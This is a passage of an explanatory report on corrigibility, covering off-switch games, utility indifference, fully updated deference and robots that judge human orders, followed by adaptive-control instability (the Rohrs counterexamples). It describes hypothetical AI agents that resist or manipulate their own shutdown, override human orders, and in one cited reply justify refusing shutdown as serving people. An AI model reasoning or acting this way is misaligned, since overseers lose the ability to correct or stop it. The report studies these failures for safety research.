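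2. It should have no incentive to stop people from pressing the button. The robots that take the free or profitable detour do.
3. It should have no incentive to press its own button or cause anyone else to press it. The reward of 100 creates one.
4. It should build other machines only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. The detour can represent a robot that removes its own ability to shut down, so the two games that violate the second demand violate this one too.

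A fifth requirement is that the machine otherwise pursue its normal goal. Nayebi (2026) still defines corrigibility as all five together. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, add that people must know enough to request shutdown when it would help, and that shutting down must not itself cause harm.

Soares and colleagues find that the failure also occurs in a more careful form of utility indifference than Carey's. They calculate the compensation separately for each action the machine might take, which makes its expected utility the same whether or not someone presses the button. The machine shuts down when someone presses the button, but until then it behaves exactly as if it were sure that nobody would.

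The compensation rule leads the machine to manipulate its own shutdown button. Suppose the machine gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. The compensation rule gives the machine the same 10 after a press, so it prefers to build the arm. The machine also won't give up even a little utility to ensure that machinery it builds will obey a shutdown command.

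The same paper, which appeared before the off-switch game, gives reasons to doubt that uncertainty about the goal can make a machine corrigible. In its deliberately simple example, designers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and assume that they can express dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It would also resist being turned off, because that would stop it from drugging people.

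### A machine with nothing left to learn

Even a machine that learns exactly as its designers intended may stop deferring to people once it has nothing left to learn from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, raises this objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website of technical explanations.

In the article's example, an AI thinks that one of three utility functions is correct and that people know which. It begins to act on the first, sees its programmers move towards the shutdown button and concludes that the first is wrong. It now considers the other two equally likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI would achieve 10 by pursuing the correct function and 0 by pursuing the wrong one, and that people would achieve 6 without it. Guessing would achieve 5 on average, so the AI would rather shut down and leave the job to people, even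 though they are less capable.

But the AI can also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is correct, and then pursue it for a payoff of 10. This is better than shutting down as long as learning reduces that payoff by less than 4. Since the AI can see this in advance, it has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain. Designers cannot easily prevent this by making the correct function impossible to learn, because the AI was willing to defer only because it thought people's behaviour reflects that function, and in that case it can learn the function by watching them.

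The original off-switch game has a single round, so the robot has no future rewards to protect. Freedman and Gleave extend it to 100 rounds with two actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot correctly concludes that the action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left to try the other, so it waits instead of shutting off. They restore obedience by letting the human answer "wait". A rational human who wanted the robot to continue would then choose that answer, so an order to shut off means the other action is no good either.

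In the version without "wait", the robot's disobedience benefits the human, because the second action really is good. This leads to the general reply to Yudkowsky that if a machine has correctly learned what people want, its refusal to shut down serves them, and someone who tries to stop it is making a mistake. Gleave allows that losing deference may be acceptable if the AI has learned a person's preferences perfectly.

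Misspecification weakens the reply because the machine can finish learning and still be wrong. Arbital uses V for what people really value and T for the utility function that the AI will have after gathering all the evidence it reasonably can. If the prior or the rules for interpreting evidence are wrong, T may be far from V, and further learning only brings the machine closer to T. A machine that can foresee this already has the same incentives as one with T as its fixed goal, and it also has a reason to stop people from correcting its learning rules. In Gleave's example, an AI is convinced that a person loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the AI may decide that the person is biased against admitting to such a plain taste.

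The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) published an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky on this question in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. Russell objected that an AI could become certain of a terrible utility function only if its prior gave every better one zero probability. Even if the prior excluded the true function, he argued, it might include one so close that maximising it gave people 99.9 percent of the achievable value, probably still much more than they would achieve on their own. Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen before it is certain. He thinks every learning rule that anyone can currently state would leave the AI far from human values at that point. Alexander concludes that the dispute depends on whether the AI can end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct.

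Russell's 99.9 percent measures an error by how much value people lose, and a mistake that looks small in the design can cause a large loss. In Carey's games, one wrong sign makes an outcome worth −50 appear to be worth 54.

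## The case for judging orders with a model and erring towards obedience

Russell expects a machine's uncertainty about people to make it deferential, and Carey wants a shutdown mechanism that works whatever the machine believes. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, take a position between these. They want robots to eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but until models of people are much better, they want designers to choose methods that err towards obedience. Their example is a self-driving car, which should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in snow, but not when a child switches on manual driving by accident.

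### What disobedience can gain

Their game has many rounds. In each round the human orders one of several actions, and the robot sees the order and then does what it judges best. A list of numbers, the features φ, describes each action. For a train journey these might be the price and the travel time. The human's preferences are a list of weights θ, one for each feature, and the reward is the weighted sum θ·φ. Only the human knows θ. A noisily rational human orders each action with probability proportional to

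exp(θ·φ/β),

which extends the allow-or-stop formula of the off-switch game to any number of actions. The robot estimates θ from all the orders so far, including the latest one, and takes the action that scores best under its estimate. Researchers call this way of working back from behaviour to preferences inverse reinforcement learning.

Milli and colleagues measure a robot's obedience and its autonomy advantage. Obedience is the probability that the robot does what the human ordered. The autonomy advantage is the average reward the robot earns beyond what it would have earned by carrying out the order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so only a robot that sometimes disobeys can have a positive one.

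If the robot's prior and human model are correct, the autonomy advantage is never negative in any round. The robot picks the action with the highest expected reward from a set that includes the ordered action, so its choice is at least as good on average. A human who never errs always orders the best action, so the best robot always obeys. If the human errs, the robot still gradually learns the true weights from the orders, provided its prior gives those weights some probability. In the end it overrules only the orders that are mistakes. Blind obedience therefore loses reward whenever the human errs, although the robot may need many rounds to do better.

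Milli and colleagues simulated this with 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2, drawing the weights and features from bell curves. The robot used the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights that make the observed orders most probable, which requires no prior. Over 100 rounds its autonomy advantage rose towards its maximum, while its obedience fell towards the share of orders that were optimal. When they varied β from 1 to 10, the robot's eventual advantage was larger with a more error-prone human, but it learned more slowly. Yudkowsky's argument about fully updated machines predicts this fall in obedience, which here benefits the human.

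### Misjudging how error-prone people are

If a robot assumes the wrong β, the effect depends on how it estimates the weights. The formula for the human's orders contains θ and β only as the ratio θ/β. Suppose there are two features and the orders are most probable when this ratio is (2, −1). A maximum-likelihood robot that assumes β = 1 then infers the weights (2, −1), and one that assumes β = 5 infers (10, −5). The second robot's score for every action is five times the first's, so both rank the actions the same way and choose the same one. Milli and colleagues prove that the robot's choice is the same for any noise level it assumes.

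The same fact is an obstacle for some purposes. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), on inferring rewards in competitive games, points out that doubling both the reward and the noise level explains the behaviour equally well. No amount of data can therefore determine the scale of the reward, much as a steady stick command could not determine the roll controller's gains. A robot that only ranks actions by θ·φ doesn't need the scale, but it would if it had to weigh its owner's wishes against something measured in fixed units, such as a cost in money.

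The protection also has a technical limit. After a single order, no maximum-likelihood estimate exists, because larger weights in the right direction always make the order more probable, so the designer has to cap their size. The cap sets a fixed scale, so the assumed β can matter again when the cap binds. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses capped weights and a known noise level. If the noise level is wrong, the paper's guarantees still hold, but with an additional error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

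The Bayes-optimal robot, which averages over its posterior, has no such protection because its prior fixes a scale. If the prior for each weight is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the weights (10, −5) are about 10²⁶ times less probable than (2, −1). A Bayesian robot that assumes β = 5 therefore can't simply multiply its estimate by five. It has to compromise between the orders and the prior, which may lead it to choose a different action.

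In the car sale, a robot that assumes β = 5 obeys the owner's refusal, while one that assumes β = 50 stays 77 percent sure that the sale is good and sells the car anyway. A maximum-likelihood robot choosing between the same two possible values of the sale ignores the prior. At any β, a refusal is more probable if the sale is bad, so this robot cancels the sale whether it assumes β = 5 or β = 50.

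Milli and colleagues also prove that the maximum-likelihood robot follows the first order it receives if at least one robot that acts on an estimate of θ would follow it. A Bayesian robot may not, because its prior can outweigh a single order. They see this as a reason to prefer the cruder maximum-likelihood method, which gives people "the benefit of the doubt" early on.

This seems to conflict with the simulations of Benavoli and colleagues, in which a robot that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred. But that robot had already learned from many answers before it had to decide whether to ask, whereas the maximum-likelihood robot obeys a first order because that order is its only evidence. It has no measure of its uncertainty, and it obeys less as orders accumulate. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note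 that the methods in real-world use, such as for route planning in Google Maps, generally learn a single best estimate of this kind. They consider this a problem because many rewards can explain the same behaviour.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measured how assuming the wrong noise level affects Bayesian learners. In their simulated grid worlds, robots that overestimated people's rationality became overconfident and inferred the wrong rewards, while underestimating it did much less harm. They recommend estimating the noise level from tasks in which the person pursues a known reward or, if that isn't possible, assuming too much noise. In a study with seven users, the estimated level worked better than a default one when people gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls.

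Their advice to assume too much noise may not suit a robot that has to defer. They assume the robot starts out favouring none of the possible rewards, so weak evidence leaves it undecided and cautious. A robot with a confident, wrong prior will keep that prior if it underestimates its owner, as the seller with β = 50 does. Whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate β therefore depends on how good the prior is.

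The invariance covers only the amount of noise, so it does not help if people make a different kind of mistake. In the experiments of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming noisy rationality made the robot's inferences far worse than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and walked to a small reward nearby, unaware of a larger one further off. A robot that assumed noisy rationality concluded that the nearby reward could not be much smaller than the other.

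Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how quickly such errors grow for maximum-likelihood learners. In the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Their construction is contrived, because it alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the robot observes. But they also prove that if the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward weights, the expected squared error in the weights is at most proportional to the error in the human model. They also collected data from ten people playing a moon-landing game, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed model moved closer to how these people played, the error in the inferred reward shrank with no sudden jumps, though the robot had only one number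 to learn, the position of the landing pad.

### Leaving out what people care about

The second kind of error concerns θ itself. A robot that acts on an estimate of θ can follow an order only if some set of weights would make the ordered action the best one. For example, a heating controller might choose between 16, 20 and 24 degrees, with temperature as its only feature. A positive weight on warmth makes 24 best, and a negative weight makes 16 best. No weight makes 20 the single best choice, so the controller will overrule an owner who asks for it, however often they repeat the order.

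Milli and colleagues gave maximum-likelihood robots models with between 1 and 20 features, while the simulated human's preferences always depended on ten. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they would have been with the correct model, and their autonomy advantage could be negative, meaning they would have served their owner better by obeying. Milli and colleagues call this "the rebellion regret". Robots with surplus features were more obedient than they should have been, but their autonomy advantage was still positive. They still approached the highest possible value because they could learn to give the irrelevant features a weight of zero.

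Leaving a feature out of the robot's model rules out every hypothesis in which that feature matters, just as permanently fixing its weight at zero would. When the human gives an order for a reason the robot cannot represent, the order looks like a mistake, and the robot learns to override such orders. Extra features make the robot less likely to override orders, probably because they give it more ways to explain an order, particularly when it has seen only a few. It is therefore better to give the robot a model of preferences that is too complex than one that is too simple.

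### A trial period of obedience

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for the robot to detect missing features. For the first ten rounds, the burn-in period, the robot obeys every order. For each of these orders, it fits the weights to that order alone and checks whether the ordered action comes out best. If its features are adequate, it should almost always agree with the order. If the rate of agreement is clearly below one, the robot obeys permanently, and otherwise it starts judging orders for itself. In the simulations, robots with this test did better than plain maximum-likelihood robots when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

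The heating controller would fail this test as soon as its owner asked for 20 degrees. Carey describes a robot that would pass it and still be dangerous. Because of a programming error, this robot treats a good action and a bad action as the same action, and whenever it chooses that action, it performs the bad one. The human keeps ordering the good action, and the robot's predictions appear perfect because it cannot tell the two apart. After the burn-in period it performs the bad action repeatedly, and its losses grow without limit. If the good action is shutting down, the robot may ignore shutdown orders permanently.

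The objection is correct because the test uses the robot's own categories to compare orders with the model, so it cannot detect an error in those categories. The damage depends on whether the people watching notice the error. If the robot already performs the bad action during the trial, they can see that it isn't doing what they ordered. The error stays hidden if the robot executes orders correctly during the trial through a separate mechanism, or if nobody gives the order in question. Shutdown orders are rare, so ten ordinary rounds could easily contain none. People could reduce this risk by ordering a shutdown during the trial. Carey's wider point still stands, that a safeguard against one kind of error leaves the machine incorrigible with respect to the others, since Milli and colleagues designed their test only to detect missing features.

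The test can fail to detect even missing features, a problem neither paper discusses. If the robot has one feature, only two of the ten actions can ever be best, those with the highest and lowest values, so the test soon detects a problem. If it has nine features, ten randomly drawn actions can each be best under some set of weights, just as each corner of a triangle is the furthest point in some direction. A robot that lacks only one of the human's ten features will therefore pass every time. This probably does little harm in the simulation, where one feature accounts on average for a tenth of the variation in reward, but in a real household the missing feature could be whether somebody gets hurt. The advice to add features makes the test even less able to detect missing ones, because a robot with twenty features would pass even if all twenty were irrelevant.

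In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tried a different test on real people. Their robot infers the person's noise level together with the weights. If the person looks very erratic under every possible set of weights, a feature is probably missing. Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee, keeping it away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. In one arrangement, the robot correctly found that it could not explain their behavior. In another, some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and from such a path the robot confidently inferred that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

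This is a real counterpart to Carey's example, since a wrong model explained the behaviour well. Other participants ignored the laptop when choosing their paths, which lowered the robot's confidence, so more varied demonstrations can help. Bobu and colleagues add that a robot with more expressive hypotheses will more easily mistake a missing feature for slight human error.

Designers also have to decide what the robot should do once it detects a problem. The robot of Milli and colleagues obeys from then on. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by the group behind the laptop experiment, takes nearly the opposite approach. When a person pushes the arm in a way the robot cannot explain, the robot changes its objective little or not at all. In a study with twelve people, this reduced errors when the robot lacked the relevant feature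 and made no significant difference when the robot had it. The rule suits that task because someone who straightens a tilted cup doesn't want the robot to change how high it carries the cup. If a robot applied the same rule to an order to stop, it would dismiss the order as noise, as Carey's robot with the sign error does.

### What the simulations leave out

Milli and colleagues simulate humans with a formula that makes exactly the kind of errors the robot expects. The studies with real people have only seven, ten and twelve participants, and they measure how well robots infer preferences, not whether people can stop a robot that disagrees with them.

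The simulated rewards are linear, with weights and features drawn from bell curves, so they include nothing like the rare loss of 50 in Carey's games. An average also hides such losses, because a robot with a positive autonomy advantage can still occasionally do something terrible. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a later method, AssistanceZero, which produced an effective assistant for the building game Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. That result concerns how well the assistant helps and doesn't show how obedient it would be with a wrong model.

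The rounds are also independent, so nothing the robot does in one affects the next. It cannot disable a switch or gain anything by avoiding shutdown, and an owner whom it overrules simply gives another order. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which the steps of a task are connected. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. After two blocks, the human can place the next one beside the others or on top. Only the side is right for the shape the human wants, while both places are equally good for the other shape. Suppose the robot assumes that the human chooses a good place without considering what the choice will tell the robot. Seeing a block at the side then doubles its odds on the shape the human wants. If the robot started more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape,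 this is not enough to change its mind, and it completes the wrong shape whatever the human does. This happens even though the human makes no mistakes and the right shape was among the robot's hypotheses.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with a robot that assumes the human chose the block partly to send a message. By the same arithmetic, a maximum-likelihood robot would also succeed, because it has no prior to overcome and a block at the side is twice as probable under the right shape. That supports Milli and colleagues' preference for the cruder estimate. But if the human put that one block on top by mistake, the maximum-likelihood robot would choose the wrong shape, whereas a robot with a good prior and some allowance for error might not.

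## The case against adaptive controllers: the Rohrs counterexamples

The dispute over wrong models in adaptive control reached a crisis with an MIT doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, 1982). Rohrs examined how the leading adaptive algorithms of the day, which had proofs of stability, would behave on plants that broke the assumptions of those proofs. The algorithms repeatedly became unstable in simulation. Rohrs then published the argument with Lena Valavani and Michael Athans, who had supervised the thesis, and Gunter Stein. Valavani had co-invented one of the algorithms they criticised.

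### What the proofs assumed

Engineers often write a linear plant as a fraction in the symbol s, which stands for taking a rate of change. The plant dy/dt = −y + 2u becomes

y = [2/(s + 1)]·u.

The roots of the denominator are the plant's poles, and the roots of the numerator are its zeros. Each pole describes a motion that the plant makes by itself, and the pole at −1 gives a motion that dies away as exp(−t). The relative degree is the number of poles minus the number of zeros, which is one for this plant. In a stable plant with no zeros, each pole eventually adds 90 degrees of phase lag as the frequency rises.

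As Rohrs and colleagues explain, the proofs of the late 1970s required this number because knowing it let the designer split the system into two parts connected in a loop. One part contains the plant and never shifts a signal by more than 90 degrees at any frequency, a property called positive realness. The other part contains the adaptation and is passive, which roughly means it can absorb energy but not supply it. These two properties do not depend on how strongly either part amplifies a signal, so the proofs needed no limit on the gain of the adaptation.

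Rohrs points out that real plants have small delays as well as unmodeled dynamics such as actuator lag, and that no finite number of poles can describe a delay exactly. One extra pole is enough to push the phase lag past 90 degrees at some frequency, and the proof then no longer applies. This does not make the system unstable, but the adaptation gain now matters.

### Why the adaptation has no maximum gain

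As in the roll example, the adaptation law multiplies a measured signal by the tracking error and integrates the product to obtain a gain, which the controller then multiplies by the same signal. If w is the measured signal and e is the error, the correction is, apart from its sign and starting value,

w(t) · ∫ w(τ)·e(τ) dτ.

Suppose that w = b + c·sin(ωt) and e = a·sin(ωt), so both contain a sine wave of the same frequency. Their product contains ac·sin²(ωt), which is never negative and averages ac/2. The integral therefore keeps growing, by about ac/2 every second. Multiplying by w again gives a correction that includes

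(ac²/2)·t·sin(ωt).

The error has stayed the same size, but the correction at the same frequency grows in proportion to time.

Rohrs and colleagues define the gain of this whole operation as the largest possible ratio of output size to input size, where a signal's size is the square root of the integral of its square. Over a time T, the input's size grows as T^0.5 and the output's as T^1.5, so their ratio grows as T and has no upper bound. Rohrs and colleagues prove this for any positive b, c and ω.

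An ordinary integrator also has unlimited gain, but only for a constant input. Multiplying by w before and after the integration moves the unlimited gain to whatever frequency w and e have in common. They can share a frequency because the operator gives a command containing a sine wave that the plant cannot follow exactly, or because a disturbance enters the measured output and so appears in both signals.

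The theorem establishes unlimited gain but does not by itself prove instability. Rohrs and colleagues call the rest of their argument "somewhat heuristic" and support it with simulations.

### The plant and the runs

Their test plant is

y = [2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] · u.

The designer assumes only that the plant is first-order, like the first factor. The second factor is the unmodeled dynamics. Its poles, at −15 ± 2i, make its response decay fifteen times as fast as that of the first factor, and it does little more to a slowly changing signal than delay it by about 0.13 seconds. But it raises the plant's relative degree from one to three.

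The reference model is 3/(s + 3), and the controller sets u = k_y·y + k_r·r, where r is the command. The adaptation law is the one from the roll example with γ = 1, so k_y changes at the rate −y·e and k_r at the rate −r·e. Without the second factor, the ideal gains would be k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5. The simulations start from k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14.

If these starting gains never changed, the system would be linear and stable even with the hidden factor, so no bounded command or disturbance could make its output grow without limit. A controller that did not adapt would therefore have remained stable in every run in the table.

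| Command r | Disturbance d | Approximate length of plot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85·sin(16.1t) | None | 20 s | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0·sin(8t) | None | 20 s | No instability |
| 2 | 0.5·sin(16.1t) | 72 s | Unstable through phase lag |
| 2 | 0.5·sin(8t) | 560 s | Unstable through drift |
| 0 | 3 | 1,120 s | Unstable through drift |

### Instability through phase lag

Rohrs and colleagues chose 16.1 radians per second because the plant lags by 180 degrees at that frequency. The reference model lags by only about 79 degrees there, so the plant cannot match the model's output and a sine wave remains in the error. The adaptation keeps increasing the gain on that sine wave, and at a 180-degree lag the correction reinforces the error.

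At first this does little harm, since the plant barely responds at such a high frequency. With the starting gains, a sine wave in the control input at that frequency comes out at about 6 percent of its size, so the adaptation must amplify the error about sixteenfold before the gain around the loop exceeds one. (Both figures are calculated here from the published plant.) In the first run, the oscillation and the controller gains grew steadily until the loop gain reached one, and then every signal grew very fast. The controller gains were still well within the range that would have been stable if held fixed.

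At 8 radians per second the lag is only 133 degrees, so a larger gain does not turn the correction into reinforcement, and the second run stayed stable. But that run lasted only 20 seconds, and the slower kind of instability took minutes to appear in other runs. The run is good evidence that the frequency matters, but by itself it only weakly supports the conclusion that the controller would stay stable indefinitely.

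A designer could avoid the first failure by keeping high frequencies out of the command. That doesn't help in the third run, where the command is constant and the sine wave comes from a disturbance the designer doesn't control. According to Rohrs and colleagues, filtering the plant's output doesn't fix the basic problem either, and filtering the error only lowers the dangerous frequency.

### Instability through drift

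The last run in the table is the simplest and perhaps the most damaging, because the controller only has to hold the output at zero against a constant disturbance. It also allows a short derivation of parameter drift. Nguyen's *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* gives the adaptation law for this kind of task, but the calculation of the time to failure is this report's own, not from either paper.

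Let y be the measured output, including the disturbance. With a zero command, the reference model's output is also zero, so the error e is just y. The law for k_y becomes dk_y/dt = −y². Writing K for −k_y, the strength of the feedback, gives

dK/dt = e².

A square is never negative, so K can only rise. It would stop rising if the error reached zero, but it cannot do so. When the plant has settled, its own response to the control is −2K·y, and adding the disturbance d gives y = d − 2K·y, or

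y = d/(1 + 2K).

A stronger feedback makes the error smaller, but no finite K makes it zero, so K keeps rising.

If the plant really were 2/(s + 1), the drift would be harmless. Feedback of strength K moves its pole from −1 to −(1 + 2K), so the plant is stable at any positive K and settles faster as K grows. With the hidden factor, the poles are instead the roots of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K.

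The Routh test checks stability without finding the roots. For a cubic with positive coefficients, the product of the two middle coefficients must exceed the last one. Here 31 × 259 = 8,029 must exceed 229 + 458K, so the system is stable only if K is below about 17. At that limit it oscillates at √259, or 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the plant lags by 180 degrees. Nguyen reaches the same limit by a different method, calculating how far a modified adaptive law must restrain the gain to keep this plant stable.

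Combining the growth rule with the formula for the error shows that (1 + 2K)³ increases by 6d² every second. Starting from K = 0.65 with d = 3, K reaches 17 after about 800 seconds. This fits the published plot, which covers 1,120 seconds and ends in instability. Meanwhile, the error falls from about 1.3 to less than 0.09, so anyone who watched only the output would see the controller's performance improve until shortly before it failed.

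In the fourth run, k_y drifts for the same reason, even though the command is 2 and the disturbance is a sine wave. The measured output contains a constant and a sine wave, and the error contains the same sine wave, so the product of the output and the error keeps pushing k_y in one direction. The command gain k_r also grows, which keeps the average output close to 2. Rohrs and colleagues report that the output seemed to settle into a steady oscillation while k_y drifted.

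They also tried a less damped hidden factor, 100/(s² + 8s + 100), with a disturbance only a fifth as large, 0.1·sin(8t). The gains drifted more slowly, but the system became unstable in about the same time because the feedback gain had a lower stability limit, about 4.4 by the Routh test.

The gain can drift even without unmodeled dynamics. Nguyen gives an example in which the plant is truly first-order and the disturbance is chosen so that the output decays to zero as (1 + t)^(−5/12). The gain still grows without limit, because the output decays too slowly for the integral of its square to be finite. The disturbance causes the drift, and the unmodeled dynamics determine how far the gain can drift before the plant becomes unstable.

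### How small a disturbance is enough

According to Rohrs and colleagues, even a tiny disturbance will eventually make the system unstable through drift if it never stops. They add that the time required is inversely proportional to the square of whatever part of the disturbance remains in the output. The formula above gives the same relationship. If the constant disturbance were 0.3 instead of 3, the failure would take about 22 hours, and at 0.01 it would take more than two years.

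A rapid disturbance of the same size is much worse. Rohrs and colleagues give the example of the 60-hertz hum of mains electricity, which no designer can keep out entirely. The feedback hardly reduces a signal that fast, so the error stays at its full size as K grows. By the same reasoning, a hum of amplitude 0.01 would bring K to its limit in less than four days. Growth at that rate could be a serious danger in a chemical plant that runs for months but irrelevant in a missile that flies for a minute.

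These times also show that the first published version contained a mistake. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) reported in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that disturbances of a few millionths caused instability within a short simulation. One was a constant 0.000003, which by the formula would take about 25 million years to cause instability. According to the 1983 report, Bernie Cyr and Peter Kokotovic found errors in the simulations, and the corrected version of that run used a disturbance of 3. The correction doesn't change the mechanism, but the original numbers made it look far more urgent than it was.

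### The verdict on practical use

The argument covers the existing adaptive algorithms as a class. Rohrs sorted them into four groups that work in continuous time and three that work in discrete steps, and found the same multiply, integrate, multiply structure in all of them. The discrete ones include the self-tuning regulator of Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark. Rohrs concluded in his thesis that none of these algorithms "can be used with confidence in a practical control system design" and that instability was very likely.

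Rohrs and colleagues base this conclusion on the facts that physical systems always have unmodeled dynamics at high enough frequencies and that no plant can be isolated from disturbances. In the 1983 report, they write that as long as the algorithms react harmfully to disturbances, they "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives to other methods of control". They also list a third cause of instability, which is any command that leaves a lasting error because the plant cannot match the model.

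The 1985 journal version drops the third cause and is more careful about the other two. It says that the algorithms are likely to produce unstable systems if engineers implement them exactly as published. It recommends considering them only where engineers can guarantee stable control by other means, possibly by switching to a backup controller known to be stable or adding other "safety nets". It also accepts that a sufficiently varied command, mostly at low frequencies, might prevent the drift. In a commentary printed with it, Åström replied that the infinite-gain argument did not capture every aspect of the problem. Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005) described the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms.

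## The defence of adaptive control: why it fails and how it was repaired

Karl Johan Åström, whose self-tuning regulator was one of the algorithms Rohrs and colleagues had criticized, answered them in 1985, and Anderson reviewed the dispute twenty years later. They replied that the condition Rohrs and colleagues had violated, the 90-degree limit on phase lag, is sufficient for stability but not necessary. They traced the failures in the simulations to inputs that either varied too little to identify the plant or varied at frequencies where the designer's model was wrong. They also pointed out that adaptive controllers were already working in industry. Even so, Anderson considers practitioners' distrust of adaptive control warranted, because several methods had failed for reasons that nobody saw at first. He thinks confidence depends on explaining those failures and finding remedies.

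### A weaker condition for stability

A 1985 theorem by Petar Kokotovic and colleagues, which Annaswamy and Fradkov summarise, shows how much weaker the condition can be. It assumes that the adaptation is slow, so that the controller's gains hardly change during one cycle of the signals and only the average effect of many cycles matters. With a single adjustable gain, small errors in that gain die away if

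Σ P(ν)·Re W(iν) > 0.

The sum runs over the frequencies ν in the signal that the gain multiplies, and P(ν) is the signal's power at each one. W describes how the loop responds when the gain is correct. Its real part, Re W, is positive where the loop lags by less than 90 degrees and negative where it lags by between 90 and 270 degrees. The older proofs required Re W to be positive at every frequency, but here the positive terms only have to outweigh the negative ones. With several gains, the inequality must hold for every combination of them.

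A rough calculation from the published Rohrs plant supports the defence. With the gains that would be ideal for the first-order model, the loop's lag passes 90 degrees at about 4.7 radians per second, and sine waves above that frequency push the gains the wrong way. All the sine waves in the simulations were above it, at 8 and 16.1 radians per second. The remaining inputs were constants, and a constant can determine only one of the controller's two gains. A command that varied at 1 radian per second would have avoided both problems.

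This answers only part of the criticism, because a designer can choose the command but not the disturbances. Many controllers also have to hold a temperature or pressure constant for months, so their operators don't want a command that varies.

### Bursting

A controller with a constant command can run quietly for a long time, break into violent oscillation and then settle again. Engineers call this bursting. Anderson explains it with a first-order plant that has two unknown numbers, b and c. In discrete time, such a plant is

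y(k+1) = (1 − c)·y(k) + b·u(k),

where k counts the time steps. If the input u is constant, the output settles at (b/c)·u, so the data reveal the ratio b/c and nothing else about the two numbers. A plant with b = 1 and c = 0.5 settles at the same output as one with b = 2 and c = 1.

Suppose b = 1 and c = 0.5, and the controller must hold the output at 1. It sets u(k) = −θ₁·y(k) + θ₂, and the ideal gains are θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = 1. But every pair with θ₂ = θ₁ + 0.5 holds the output at 1 if nothing disturbs it. Small disturbances can therefore move the gains far along this line while the output looks perfect.

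The pairs differ in how they respond to a disturbance. At each step, the controller multiplies any deviation from 1 by 0.5 − θ₁. At the ideal gains, the deviation disappears in one step. At θ₁ = 1.5, it changes sign at every step and never shrinks, and above 1.5 it grows.

For example, suppose the gains have wandered to 1.6 and 2.1, and a small disturbance moves the output to 1.1. The standard adaptation law that Annaswamy and Fradkov give for this kind of plant, with both of its constants set to 1, then produces the outputs 0.89, 1.26, 0.48, 1.79, −0.14, 1.42, 0.89 and 1.05. During these eight steps θ₁ falls from 1.6 to about 0.6, because the wide swings in the output provide data that distinguish between pairs of gains that looked the same at rest. This correction ends the instability, but once the output is steady again, the gains can wander towards the next burst.

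Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that bursting can happen in any system that identifies and controls a plant at the same time, if disturbances are present and the input is not varied enough.

### How varied the input has to be

The formal requirement is persistent excitation. Write φ for the list of signals that the adjustable gains multiply. The input is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number α such that

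∫ φ(τ)·φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ α·I

over every window from t to t + T, where I is the identity matrix. In words, take any combination of the gains and ask how strongly the signals test it. Within every window, the total has to be at least α. In the bursting example, the signals are (−y(k), y(k+1)), which equal (−1, 1) when the output rests at 1. They test the difference between θ₁ and θ₂ but not their sum, so the total for the sum is zero however long the window. An input that varies at first and then dies away also fails, because later windows contain too little of it.

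Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the gains to reach their true values, but not for good tracking on an undisturbed plant.

When something does disturb the plant, the amount of excitation matters. For a plant whose states the controller can measure, a 1986 result by Narendra and Annaswamy guarantees that all signals stay bounded if

ε₀ > k₀·v_max,

where ε₀ is the level of excitation, v_max is the largest disturbance and k₀ depends on the reference model. For the roll controller, if the designer knew b, k₀ would be 1/4. Narendra and Annaswamy also proved a partial converse. For some adaptive systems and some disturbances, there are commands for which the gain runs off to infinity. The defenders' own theory therefore confirms the drift that Rohrs and colleagues found in simulation, and it gives a condition for avoiding it. Meeting that condition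 means deliberately shaking the plant harder than the disturbances do, which a pilot or the operator of a chemical reactor may refuse to allow.

### Repairs to the adaptation law

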